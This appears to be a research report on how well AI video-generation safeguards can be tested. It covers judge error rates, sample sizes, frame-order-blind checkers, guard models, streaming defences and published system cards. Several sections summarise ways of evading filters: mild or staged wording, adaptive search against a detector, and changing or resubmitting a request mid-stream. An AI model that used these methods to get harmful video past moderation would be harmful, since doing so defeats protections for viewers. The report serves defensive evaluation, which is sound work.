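Comparing systems requires knowing the judge's error rates on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on one system, and 90% and 70% on the other, the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. A video judge could easily behave like this if, for example, one generator often distorts faces and the judge mistakes the distortions for injuries.

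*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges can perform badly outside the conditions in which their makers validated them. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for language-model responses to several kinds of attack. On average, four specialised safety judges were only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the many obvious refusals, so the judges' accuracy over all responses would have been higher. The finding is still relevant to attack success rates, because flagged responses are the ones that count as successes. If a judge is near chance, the denominator in the correction formula is near zero, which makes the formula useless.

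Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If the judge's specificity is 95%, a target that never produces an unsafe clip has a 5% chance of a false success on one attempt. After ten attempts the chance is 40%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The correction above applies to clips, so a tester can't apply it directly to a per-target rate. It is better to have people check the flagged clips for every target that counts as a success. If there are too many to check, *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged responses per target instead of stopping at the first.

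Cao and colleagues had people check some of their judge's verdicts. Participants confirmed 87% of the clips it had labelled harmful, so the researchers reduced the 32.7% rate proportionally, to 28.5%. The adjustment is sensible but approximate, because nearly all the checked clips came from the prompt search and none came from the unaltered requests, whose clips nobody had saved. It also ignores harmful clips that the judge missed.

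A confirmation rate such as that 87% doesn't carry over to other tests either, even with the same judge. With the hypothetical judge above, people would confirm about 80% of flagged clips when the observed rate is 20%, but only 30% when it is 7%.

### Small samples and thresholds

Even with a perfect judge, 17 successes out of 52 targets are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 22% and 46%, at 95% confidence. A result of zero is also uncertain. Setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials, to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

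$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a service that generates a million clips of the kind tested each month would produce 10,000 failures a month.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty prompts with ten render seeds each produce 300 clips, but if some prompts are dangerous and others safe, the number of prompts matters more than the number of clips. Even if all thirty prompts are safe, almost 10% of all such prompts could still be dangerous.

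Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. After 520 trials without a failure, a rate of 0.5% is about fourteen times as well supported as a rate of 1%. But a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as well supported as a rate of 0.1%, so the test barely distinguishes them. Even with 100,000 trials, Kaur's assumed practical limit, a clean result cannot reach a factor of two for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Generating 100,000 eight-second clips with Veo 3.1 would cost $320,000. Kaur audited eight existing test suites and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

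More skilful testing can still help when adding more clips doesn't. Kaur argues that a procedure's value depends on the difference between its success rates on unsafe and safe systems. If a search succeeds on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed search is nine times as likely if the system is safe. If it succeeds on 90% and 85%, a failed search is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is safe. The attack has the same success rate on unsafe systems in both cases, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. The developer of a video service could estimate both rates by running the search on an unfiltered copy of the model and on a version with a well-tested repair.

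Detecting a difference between methods takes a larger sample than many studies have. In Cao and colleagues' final comparison, the search succeeded on 26 of 123 targets and the unaltered requests on 17. Both succeeded on eight, so the evidence for a difference comes from the 27 targets where only one did. The search succeeded on 18 of those and the unaltered requests on nine. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The researchers rightly say that their sample can't settle which method is better, but this doesn't show that the methods are equal. If the search really does succeed on two thirds of the targets where only one method works, a study would need roughly 310 targets in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

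The sample used to set a checker's threshold can affect the success rate more than the sample of targets does. Cao and colleagues' output checker scored each sampled frame and blocked the clip if any score exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to block 5% of harmless clips, but they had only 30 such clips, and 5% of 30 is one or two clips. When they resampled those 30 clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. Across that range, the success rate of the unaltered requests on the 52 targets went from 27% to 62%. Cao and colleagues report this range, and their main conclusions hold throughout it, but the 32.7% depends heavily on which 30 clips they used. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 clips, which a developer with a working service can collect cheaply from consenting users or licensed footage.

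### Services that change and prompts that age

A tester who repeats a test of a hosted service a month later may be testing a different system. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. The paper also reports that harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions. A suspension can bias the result because the completed tests may differ from the missing ones. If a tester works through the categories in order and loses the account halfway, the final rate covers only the earlier categories. Running the requests in random order avoids this. A tester comparing two services should alternate between them rather than finish one before starting the other. Repeating a small fixed set of requests at intervals can show whether a service has changed during the test.

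The same prompt and seed may not reproduce a clip, even if the model hasn't changed. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six still-image models on three types of graphics processor. Exact repeats gave identical images. But in most configurations, nearly every image changed when it was generated in a batch instead of alone, and changing the processor also affected the images. The cause is probably rounding. The order in which a computer adds long lists of numbers depends on the batch, which leads to small rounding differences that then grow. On a hosted service, the batch may depend on what other customers request at the same time.

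Most of the changed images were equally good versions of what the prompt described, and Conde and colleagues didn't measure how often a safety verdict would change. Cao and colleagues re-rendered twelve clips on their own hardware and got exactly the same checker scores, so a tester who controls the whole setup can reproduce a video result.

Test prompts also become less reliable over time. Cao and colleagues' targets date from 2024, when Miao and colleagues published T2VSafetyBench. A developer can train a model or a filter on public prompts, deliberately or by accident, and the success rate will then fall further than the real risk. Miao and colleagues slow this down by releasing the prompts that came from attack methods only on request and for research. But those methods were designed for still-image diffusion models, and some exploit a particular text encoder, so a low success rate on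 a new video model with a different encoder may only mean that the old attacks no longer work. An assessor can check for both problems by writing new requests for the same harms. A much higher success rate on the new requests suggests that the old ones have become a poor test.

An attack success rate can be misleading if some of the prompts don't ask for anything prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts for language models and found that it included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study reported success rates of over 80% in that category as evidence of weak safeguards. For video, at least two people should confirm that a clip fulfilling each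 request would break the rules of the service under test.

### What a report has to state

Kaur describes a harm rate as the joint result of the model, the attack method, the judge's rules, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate for the same model. A report has to describe all five before readers can compare its rate with another.

| Item | What to state |
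|---|---|
| System | Exact version, test dates, type of access, and which filters and checkers were active |
| Running conditions | For a model on the tester's own hardware: processor, batch size, numerical precision and generation settings |
| Targets | Number per category, source, age, whether they are public, and who confirmed that they break the rules |
| Definition of success | Whether the clip must contain the requested harm or any harm, and whether it must reach the user |
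| Unit | Per attempt or per target, with the number of attempts per target |
| Budget | Clips rendered during the search, rounds of feedback, and the result for unaltered requests with the same budget |
| Seeds | Which seeds selected the prompts and which produced the reported rate, or confirmation that the reported clips were new |
| Judge | Name and version, and sensitivity and specificity on clips from this system and this attack, with the number of human labels |
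| Thresholds | The value for each checker and judge, the number of clips used to set it, and the success rate at other plausible values |
| Counts | Successes, refusals, technical errors and missing tests as raw numbers, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated attempts on one target |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Readers can rarely resolve the ambiguity unless the researchers kept detailed records. A file with one row per attempt, giving the target, seed, verdicts and date, would let others recalculate the rate in whichever unit they need. The file doesn't have to include the harmful prompts or clips.

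## Why do filters miss harmful video, and how are repairs tested?

A clip of a crowd closing in on one person can look threatening, but the same frames in reverse show the crowd dispersing. An output checker that examines frames one at a time can't tell the two clips apart, however well it recognises dangerous frames. Cao and colleagues proved this for a common type of checker, measured how often harmful clips got past such a checker, and tested several repairs.

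### Why frame order makes no difference

The checker in the study comes from still-image moderation. It takes a few frames from the clip, and a classifier gives each one a harm score between 0 and 1. The checker blocks the clip if the highest score exceeds a threshold. Averaging the scores would work less well, because one explicit frame makes a clip unsafe, but a hundred harmless frames would bring the average down.

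Suppose the checker scores all $T$ frames. Let $s(f)$ be the score of frame $f$, $b(V)$ the score of clip $V$, and $V_\pi$ the same clip after a shuffle $\pi$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} b(V)&=\max\{s(f_1),\dots,s(f_T)\}\\ b(V_\pi)&=\max\{s(f_{\pi(1)}),\dots,s(f_{\pi(T)})\}=b(V) \end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because shuffling the frames reorders their scores without changing them, so both clips get the same verdict at every threshold. If only the ordered clip is harmful, the checker must either miss it or wrongly block the shuffled one. The proof also works for a checker that turns each frame into a list of numbers and averages the lists, since an average doesn't depend on order either.

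The proof doesn't cover the many video models that record each frame's position, but some of these models also barely respond to frame order. One is X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text. Cao and colleagues ran it on 168 real clips of people in motion, shuffling each clip's frames eight times. The average match score was 0.2429 in the right order and 0.2430 after shuffling. A service that replaced its frame checker with X-CLIP would probably still miss the crowd.

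A checker can also miss harm because it never examined the unsafe frame. The checker in this study sampled eight evenly spaced frames out of 97. If three consecutive frames at a random point in the clip are unsafe, there is only about a 25% chance that it samples one of them. Scoring every frame would fix this if the classifier recognises the harm, but it wouldn't help with the crowd.

The two failures are easy to confuse in testing. Shuffling a video puts different frames in the sampled positions, so it can change a sampling checker's result even if the checker ignores frame order. An assessor who runs a shuffle test should therefore have the checker score the same frames in the original and shuffled versions.

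### Getting past a reconstructed filter

Fifty-two of Cao and colleagues' 123 targets describe harmful actions in harmless-looking stages, and the other 71 describe innocent elements that take on a harmful meaning when linked. The researchers tried each target in its original wording, as a paraphrase, as a version divided into scenes, and as the best result of an automated search. LTX-Video rendered every version with the same four seeds, which the search had not used. The table gives the share of targets for which at least one harmful clip passed both the keyword filter and the frame checker.

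| Wording | Harmful actions (52 targets) | Linked meanings (71 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Paraphrase | 28.8% | 2.8% |
| Divided into scenes | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Automated search | 44.2% | 4.2% |

None of the elaborate wordings did significantly better than the original in this small sample. A user needs no special skill to get such a clip. The keyword filter blocked only 4% of the original requests because they describe the harm in mild words.

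The rates for linked meanings may be near zero because LTX-Video failed to convey the meaning, not because the checker caught those clips. The result for harmful actions does not seem limited to LTX-Video. In tests of four other models, with one seed and 40 targets per model, the original requests succeeded on 29% to 46% of targets.

The researchers measured these rates on a filter they reconstructed from public tools. They did not test a commercial service, which may have further checks. Sora 2, for instance, also checked a transcript and a written description of the scene, which could reveal some of this harm. The 32.7% also depends on a threshold that the researchers set using only 30 harmless clips. The proof holds despite these limits, but the study does not measure how often any particular service fails.

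### What viewers recognised

Qwen2.5-VL, a language model with vision, had classified which clips were harmful. To find out whether people agreed with its classifications, Cao and colleagues recruited 110 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used 61 clips that had passed the checker and 64 harmless control clips, and prepared each in five forms. Each participant saw only one form, so nobody could compare a clip with its shuffled version. A harm rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

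| Form | Clips that had passed the checker | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the right order | 70.6% blocked | 5.0% blocked |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The order of events evidently made most of the difference in how much video participants blocked. Shuffled video flickers, so they might have blocked less of it because they couldn't follow it, but reversed video plays smoothly and they blocked even less of that. The question mentioned unsafe actions that emerge from a sequence, which may have encouraged people to look for them. If so, it had little effect on the harmless controls.

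Some of the 61 clips had passed the checker on all 97 frames. Participants blocked 5.4% of single frames from those clips, about the same share as for the controls. Lowering the threshold is therefore an unpromising repair, because plenty of legitimate video contains frames that look just as ordinary. But participants recognised most of the harm when shown eight frames in order, so a checker may not have to process the whole video at full frame rate.

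### Scoring every frame, and reading their order

Across the four wordings, the checker had passed 107 harmful clips after sampling eight frames from each. When Cao and colleagues rendered these clips again and scored all 97 frames, the checker caught 35 and passed the other 72. For original requests that described harmful actions, the success rate fell from 32.7% to 25.0% of targets.

This repair requires twelve times as many frame scores. It also increases over-refusal, because the highest of 97 scores is at least as high as the highest of eight, and the threshold is unchanged. A developer would have to measure how many more harmless clips it blocks before deciding whether catching a third of the missed clips makes the repair worthwhile.

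A better frame classifier doesn't solve the problem either. Given single frames from 29 clips in which every frame had passed the filter, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 24% of the clips. It had classified these clips as harmful when given eight frames in order.

The researchers then used the model as an order-aware detector, which scores the sequence as a whole. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike a success rate, AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

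The order-aware detector distinguished harmful clips from their shuffled versions with an AUC of 0.74. The proof implies that a frame checker that scores every frame must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on this test. Human participants' ratings reached 0.84. The detector therefore uses some information that the frame checker discards, but less than people do. It also called 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while only 11% were called harmful by a majority of participants.

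The AUC of 0.74 is partly circular, because the same model had already judged the harmful test clips to be harmful. Clips that the model happened to score too high were more likely to enter the test, where they would then raise the detector's AUC. An independent judge would remove this advantage. The harmless half of the test is also artificial, since users don't request shuffled clips. A service would need to know how the detector scores ordinary fights in action films, sports and crowded streets, which an AUC against shuffled clips doesn't measure.

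### Guard models for video

Developers can also use a guard model that applies a written policy and identifies the type of harm. SafeWatch-8B and SafeLens classify finished clips, so they could serve as output checkers. PerceptGuard examines the user's text, images, sound and video before generation. GuardReasoner-Omni can also classify all four kinds of material, and researchers have tested it on requests and existing videos. Two tests each compare a pair of these models, but no single test covers all four.

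| Guard model | Test material | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-8B | Generated clips | 54.3% | 9.2% | The full model examines every clip |
| SafeLens | Generated clips | 76.2% | 20.5% | A quick check, then reasoning if uncertain |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | Requests | 71.5% | 24.0% | Written reasoning every time |
| PerceptGuard | Requests | 86.1% | 8.6% | One pass, with no written reasoning |

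The first two rows use results from *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026). In those rows, "caught" means the guard put a clip in the correct harmful category, and the results are averages over six categories. This is a strict measure, because a service might still block some of the misclassified clips.

Nahin and colleagues report an average accuracy of 76.7% for SafeLens, 59.5% for SafeWatch and 59.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. Safe clips are only one of the seven equally weighted categories in these averages, but most clips on a real service are safe. Suppose one clip in a hundred is unsafe and the error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 clips, SafeLens would catch about 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 2,030 safe ones. SafeWatch would catch 54 and wrongly flag about 910. Everyday clips are probably easier to classify than those in the test,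 but a developer can't assume that the guard with the higher average accuracy would wrongly flag fewer of its customers' clips.

Most of SafeLens's lead doesn't seem to come from flagging clips more readily. Its first stage alone catches about 71% of unsafe clips while flagging 12.4% of safe ones, not much more than SafeWatch does. The second stage catches more unsafe clips, especially misinformation, but also raises more false alarms.

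Using two stages also reduces the average processing time. The first stage is a small classifier that uses the internal representation of a 2-billion-parameter model and takes about 0.04 seconds. If its confidence is below 90%, the system writes a caption for each frame and reasons about the clip at length, which takes about five seconds. Clips took an average of 1.76 seconds on a current data-centre processor, which implies that roughly a third of them needed the second stage. On a separate set of clips, lowering the required confidence to 60% cut the average time to 0.41 seconds with almost no change in accuracy.

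The last two rows of the table come from Jiang and colleagues, who built PerceptGuard and tested it on the 11,024 harmful requests in Multi2AV-Safety. The 550 harmless requests contained only the safe inputs left after the researchers removed the harmful ones. Of 428 harder image-text pairs that look suspicious but are harmless together, PerceptGuard flagged 42.5% and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 66.6%. Both rates would be too high for a news organisation or film studio that regularly makes borderline requests.

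PerceptGuard had an advantage on Multi2AV-Safety because its makers also built the benchmark and trained the model to recognise the same four ways of expressing harmful intent. On 24 other request tests, its lead over GuardReasoner-Omni was much smaller, with an average F1 of 89.0% compared with 86.2%. Both models have about 3 billion parameters, but PerceptGuard should be faster because it gives a verdict without generating text first.

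A guard can miss a harmful input when harmless ones accompany it. In 100 sets of requests, Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful input fixed and raised the number of harmless inputs from one to three. GuardReasoner-Omni's detection rate fell from 73% to 56%, while PerceptGuard's rose from 76% to 79%. Assessors should therefore test a guard with as many uploads as the service allows.

A filter can score well on existing footage but much worse on generated video. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its smaller model achieved an F1 of 95% on XD-Violence and 90% on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, but only 58% on SafeSora, whose clips come from text-to-video models.

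Results for SafeWatch show how much the test setup can matter. Zhu and colleagues list its accuracy on UCF-Crime as 96.4%, higher than their own model's, but Jiang and colleagues measured an F1 of 60.5% for SafeWatch on the same benchmark. The difference between accuracy and F1 can't explain this gap. GuardReasoner-Omni's figures imply that at least 129 of the 290 videos are harmful, so an accuracy of 96.4% would require an F1 of about 96%. The two evaluations probably used different instructions, labels or frame samples. A developer should therefore test a guard on the service's own clips and policy before relying on a published score.

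None of these scores shows whether a guard uses frame order. Zhu and colleagues criticise earlier guards for treating a video as a set of still images, and their model reasons about events in sequence. But a model can do well on surveillance footage by recognising weapons or flames in single frames. SafeLens samples at most one frame per second, so it could miss a brief action even if it reads the frames in order. Testing any of these models on shuffled and reversed clips would help settle the question. Reversed clips are the better control because they keep the motion smooth.

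### Video that viewers watch while it is generated

An output checker can normally examine the whole clip before the user receives any of it. A streaming generator releases video in short chunks, so viewers can change the scene while they watch. They have already seen the clip by the time a checker has examined all of it.

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, a study with the same lead author as *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, therefore measure exposure, the number of harmful frames that viewers see before the stream stops. If $a$ is the first harmful chunk, $k$ the chunk that the defence withholds, and $h_t$ the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$, then

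$$E=\sum_{t=a}^{k-1}h_t$$

Exposure is zero if the defence acts at or before the first harmful chunk. If it never acts, the sum runs to the end of the stream.

The researchers tested Self-Forcing, a streaming generator based on Wan 2.1, on 374 harmful and 225 harmless prompts. Each stream had 81 frames in seven chunks and lasted about five seconds. The most thorough defence used a video model to check every chunk before release. A defence that needed less computation first ran a small network on the generator's internal calculations, which exist before the frames do, and used the video model only on chunks that the network flagged.

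| Defence | Harmful frames shown, of 81 | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Image classifier on 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video model on selected chunks | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

The selective defence checked a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video and let through 1.44 more harmful frames per stream, which is less than a tenth of a second of video. When the researchers did a similar amount of checking on randomly chosen chunks, viewers saw 37.20 harmful frames, so the small network's selection was better than random selection. Checking time fell less sharply, from 1.85 seconds per stream to 0.56. Generating the stream took 13.1 seconds, so neither defence would add much to a viewer's wait.

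Reading the chunk as a sequence also helped, since exposure rose to 8.26 frames when an image classifier replaced the video model in the selective defence. Harmful actions that develop over time remained the hardest category, with an average of 3.89 frames shown, compared with 0.32 for pornography that was present from the start.

As in the earlier study, the judge was not fully independent, because the video model used as a defence also helped decide which chunks were harmful. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 human reviewers on 70 complete streams, and found the same ranking and most of the same benefit. By the reviewers' labels, viewers would have seen 48.6 harmful frames without a defence, 3.1 with selective checks and 1.2 with full checks.

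The test's main weakness is that every harmful prompt openly named the harm. A prompt filter blocked 366 of the 374, and the other eight produced nothing harmful, so the filter alone reduced exposure to zero. The chunk checks are more useful for requests that a filter can't recognise. On 509 requests that never named the harm, exposure was 7.91 frames without a defence and 3.26 with selective checks. An image classifier run on two frames a second did better, at 2.08. The small network was trained on openly harmful requests, and retraining it on requests that didn't name the harm reduced its exposure by almost a third on streams outside its training data.

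Selective checks are more valuable on longer streams, but more harmful content also reaches the screen. At 249 frames per stream, exposure was 134.01 frames without a defence, 8.78 with selective checks on the original budget, 3.76 with four times that budget and 2.09 with full checks. The selective defence also worked on a second streaming system, LongLive, without retraining. However, LongLive is based on the same model as Self-Forcing, so developers using a different architecture would have to test the defence again.

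### Retesting against people who know the repair

A repaired filter may pass every test that the old one failed and still be easy to get around, because those tests came from a search for weaknesses in the old filter. An attacker will look for weaknesses in the new one, and can learn about it by watching which requests succeed. If the developer uses a guard model that anyone can download, such as GuardReasoner-Omni, the attacker can also practise on a private copy.

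When Cao and colleagues adapted their prompt search to the order-aware detector from *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, the detector's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. But the clips that evaded it tended to show the harm in individual frames, where the ordinary frame checker could catch it. With both checks in place, the adapted search succeeded about 30% of the time. Retesting the detector alone would have made the repair look worthless, so testers should attack all the checks the service will use together.

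The streaming defence is weak in a different way when users change the request partway through a stream. After a change, the generator's internal calculations still reflected the harmless opening for a while, and the small network reacted too late. Selective checks then left 6.63 harmful frames on screen, compared with 10.93 without any defence and 1.48 when the video model examined every chunk. A test set without such changes would not have revealed this weakness.

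Sometimes an attacker needs no knowledge of the system. In the streaming study, submitting the same request repeatedly raised total exposure from 2.53 to 8.28 frames under selective checks and from 0.91 to 2.34 frames under full checks. A service could limit retries after a block, and the retest should then include that limit because it is part of the repair.

A useful retest requires the developer to tell the testers how the repair works and give them at least as much access as a determined attacker could get. To compare success rates fairly, the testers need to use equal search budgets and fresh seeds for the original and repaired versions. People who did not build the repair are better suited to search for weaknesses, because its builders have probably already fixed the ones they could think of.

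The developer also has to hold over-refusal constant. Any filter can stop more harmful clips by blocking more of everything, so a lower attack success rate may come from a stricter threshold rather than the repair. The developer therefore sets the original and repaired filters to block the same share of a large collection of legitimate clips, then compares how many harmful clips get through each. The legitimate collection should include action scenes, contact sports and medical training films, because an order-aware checker is most likely to make new mistakes on legitimate video in which something alarming happens.

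## What testing have developers reported, and what happened after release?

OpenAI publishes failure rates for its video and image models. Google describes its tests of Veo at some length but reports the safety results without numbers, and ByteDance has disclosed little about how it tested Seedance 2.0. After Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 came out, many complaints were about videos of celebrities, dead public figures and film characters, which even OpenAI's figures barely cover.

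### The first Sora card

The system card OpenAI published for the first Sora in December 2024 is still unusually detailed about who did the testing. External red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from September to December. OpenAI names twenty of them, along with the company Scale AI. The red-teamers used successive versions of the service while OpenAI was building its safeguards. An earlier round had tested the model without production safeguards.

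The testers used prompts, uploads and Sora's editing tools to try to get sexual, violent, illegal and misleading content. They found that certain settings for a scene weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and that a series of edits could lead to a prohibited clip that no single prompt would produce. In response, OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds and moderated uploads of people more strictly. At launch, only some users could upload pictures of people. OpenAI doesn't report how often the testers succeeded, before or after these changes.

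During nine months of early access, more than 300 artists and other creative professionals made over 500,000 requests. Some found the visible watermark a nuisance, so OpenAI let paying users download clips without it. Those clips still had C2PA metadata, which is easily lost.

The card's most detailed results are for a classifier that recognises real children in uploaded images, so that the service can reject them.

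| Test images | Number | Flagged as a real child | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The percentages here are calculated from OpenAI's counts. OpenAI's own table swaps the two adult percentages, an error readers can detect only because the counts are included. In these counts, most of the false alarms were drawings and cartoons of children. Such mistakes are tolerable for a service that wants to be cautious about minors, though animators may find them less acceptable.

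The other results rest on less evidence. For nudity and suggestive content, OpenAI used about 200 violating samples per category. The input checks stopped 97.25%, and the complete system stopped 97.59%. The difference is about one sample, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the output checks worked. A filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of violating prompts, and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were real violations. That test used about 500 synthetic prompts, which may be easier to classify than those a determined user would write.

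OpenAI's output checks sampled two frames per second for child safety and one per second for election content, so they could miss a brief event.

### Two rates for Sora 2

For Sora 2, OpenAI disclosed less about the testers and more about the results. The system card's introduction credits internal red-teamers, while a later section describes external testers from OpenAI's Red Team Network. Both groups may well have taken part. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were, when they worked, or how many clips they generated. The testing covered sexual content, extremism, self-harm, wrongdoing, violence, political persuasion, youth safety and likeness, and OpenAI again reported changes to prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds.

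For each category, OpenAI reports the share of unsafe clips that the output checks blocked ("not_unsafe") and the share of harmless clips that they let through ("not_overrefuse").

| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
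| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The checks missed only 3 in 1,000 unsafe self-harm clips, but they also blocked 54 in 1,000 harmless ones, the worst over-refusal rate in the table. These clips presumably came from adversarial prompts rather than ordinary use. Publishing the over-refusal column was a good decision, because without it the self-harm result would look like a clear success.

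The card doesn't give the number of clips behind each percentage. If the 98.40% came from 500 unsafe clips, the true miss rate could be from about 0.7% to 3.1%. With 5,000 clips, the range would be about 1.3% to 2.0%. Either clip count is consistent with "thousands" of prompts across six categories.

Sora 2's 96.04% and the first Sora's 97.59% measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that the safeguards got worse. The first Sora's figure is the share of violating samples that the whole system stopped, mostly at the input. Sora 2's figure covers only clips that a version of the model without refusals had already generated.

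### Three outcomes for still images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers a still-image system, but its format would suit video better than the one OpenAI used for Sora 2. Every adversarial prompt has one of three outcomes: the user gets a safe image, the safeguards block the request, or the user would have seen an unsafe image. These are some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the card.

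| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Preventing unsafe images from sexual prompts depended heavily on the safeguards, which blocked nine in ten of those prompts. Wrongdoing prompts mostly produced safe images without any blocking, yet users would have seen an unsafe image more than five times as often as with sexual prompts. A table with only blocking rates would not show how much each category relied on the safeguards.

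The middle column is ambiguous. OpenAI calls it "unsafe generation blocked" but defines it as any prompt that moderation stopped, and moderation acts on inputs as well as outputs. Nobody knows whether a prompt blocked at the input would have produced an unsafe image. In the first column, a "safe" image may be one in which the model failed to draw what the user asked for. Unlike Sora 2's card, this one also gives no over-refusal rate.

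OpenAI again omits the sample sizes, but here they can be inferred from the percentages. The smallest test set that fits the extremism results is 39 prompts. At that size, the drop in unsafe images shown, from 2.56% for the previous model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, to 0.00%, is a difference of one image. Zero failures in 39 prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The sexual-content results fit a set of 193 prompts, with unsafe images falling from four to one.

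OpenAI compared the models on the same prompts and reported that none of the changes in unsafe images shown was statistically significant. It warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the prompts don't represent ordinary use.

### What Google and ByteDance disclose

Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* reports that the development team ran automated safety tests as it built the model. A separate group ran "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision, using prompts kept apart from training and development. Red-teamers looked for new kinds of failure, and an internal council reviewed all the evidence before release.

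Google reports its content safety results in a few sentences. It found policy violations, fixed "specific issues" before launch, and concluded that its safeguards "effectively" reduced violations. It doesn't give violation rates before and after, so the reduction could have been, for example, from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 0.1%.

Google gives more detail about other risks. To test for bias, it generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and found that Veo 3 tended towards lighter skin tones when the prompt didn't specify race, but it doesn't say how large the effect was. It found that the image-to-video model could make "quite good" deepfakes, though worse ones than dedicated tools. It also found little evidence that Veo 3 could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear or explosive weapons, partly because the model rendered text badly and got the physics wrong. Those findings depend on the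 model's weaknesses in 2025, so a better model would need new tests.

It is hard to tell how much outsiders contributed to the testing. In the technical report, Google announces four forms of evaluation but lists only three. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* lists evaluations by independent external experts, but its *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) omits them from the equivalent list. The Veo 3 card does mention external red-teamers, so outsiders evidently had some role.

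Google's later model cards also give little detail on safety. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Veo 3.1 Lite won 54.6% of text-to-video quality comparisons across 1,000 prompts. It also reports that its safety evaluations found no regression. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash gives no results from its human or automated red-teaming.

ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) rates the model's quality in detail, including how well it performs Chinese opera. One paragraph of the introduction mentions a "structured safety assessment framework" but doesn't explain what it assesses or who carries it out.

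CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing service, gave more information with the international release. In *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), it says the company's safety and intellectual property teams tested the model extensively with an outside red-teaming partner. CapCut doesn't name the partner, describe its access or give any results.

### Complaints after Sora 2

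At launch, OpenAI did not support text prompts for videos of public figures, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had consented through Sora's likeness feature. Users still made clips of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI restricted such clips only after the three men's estates and an actors' union objected, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

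All three men were dead, and the system card doesn't define "public figure", so the clips may have come from a gap in OpenAI's policy rather than a failure of the filter. If so, better classifiers would not have helped. An assessor would have needed to ask before release whose likeness the policy was meant to protect.

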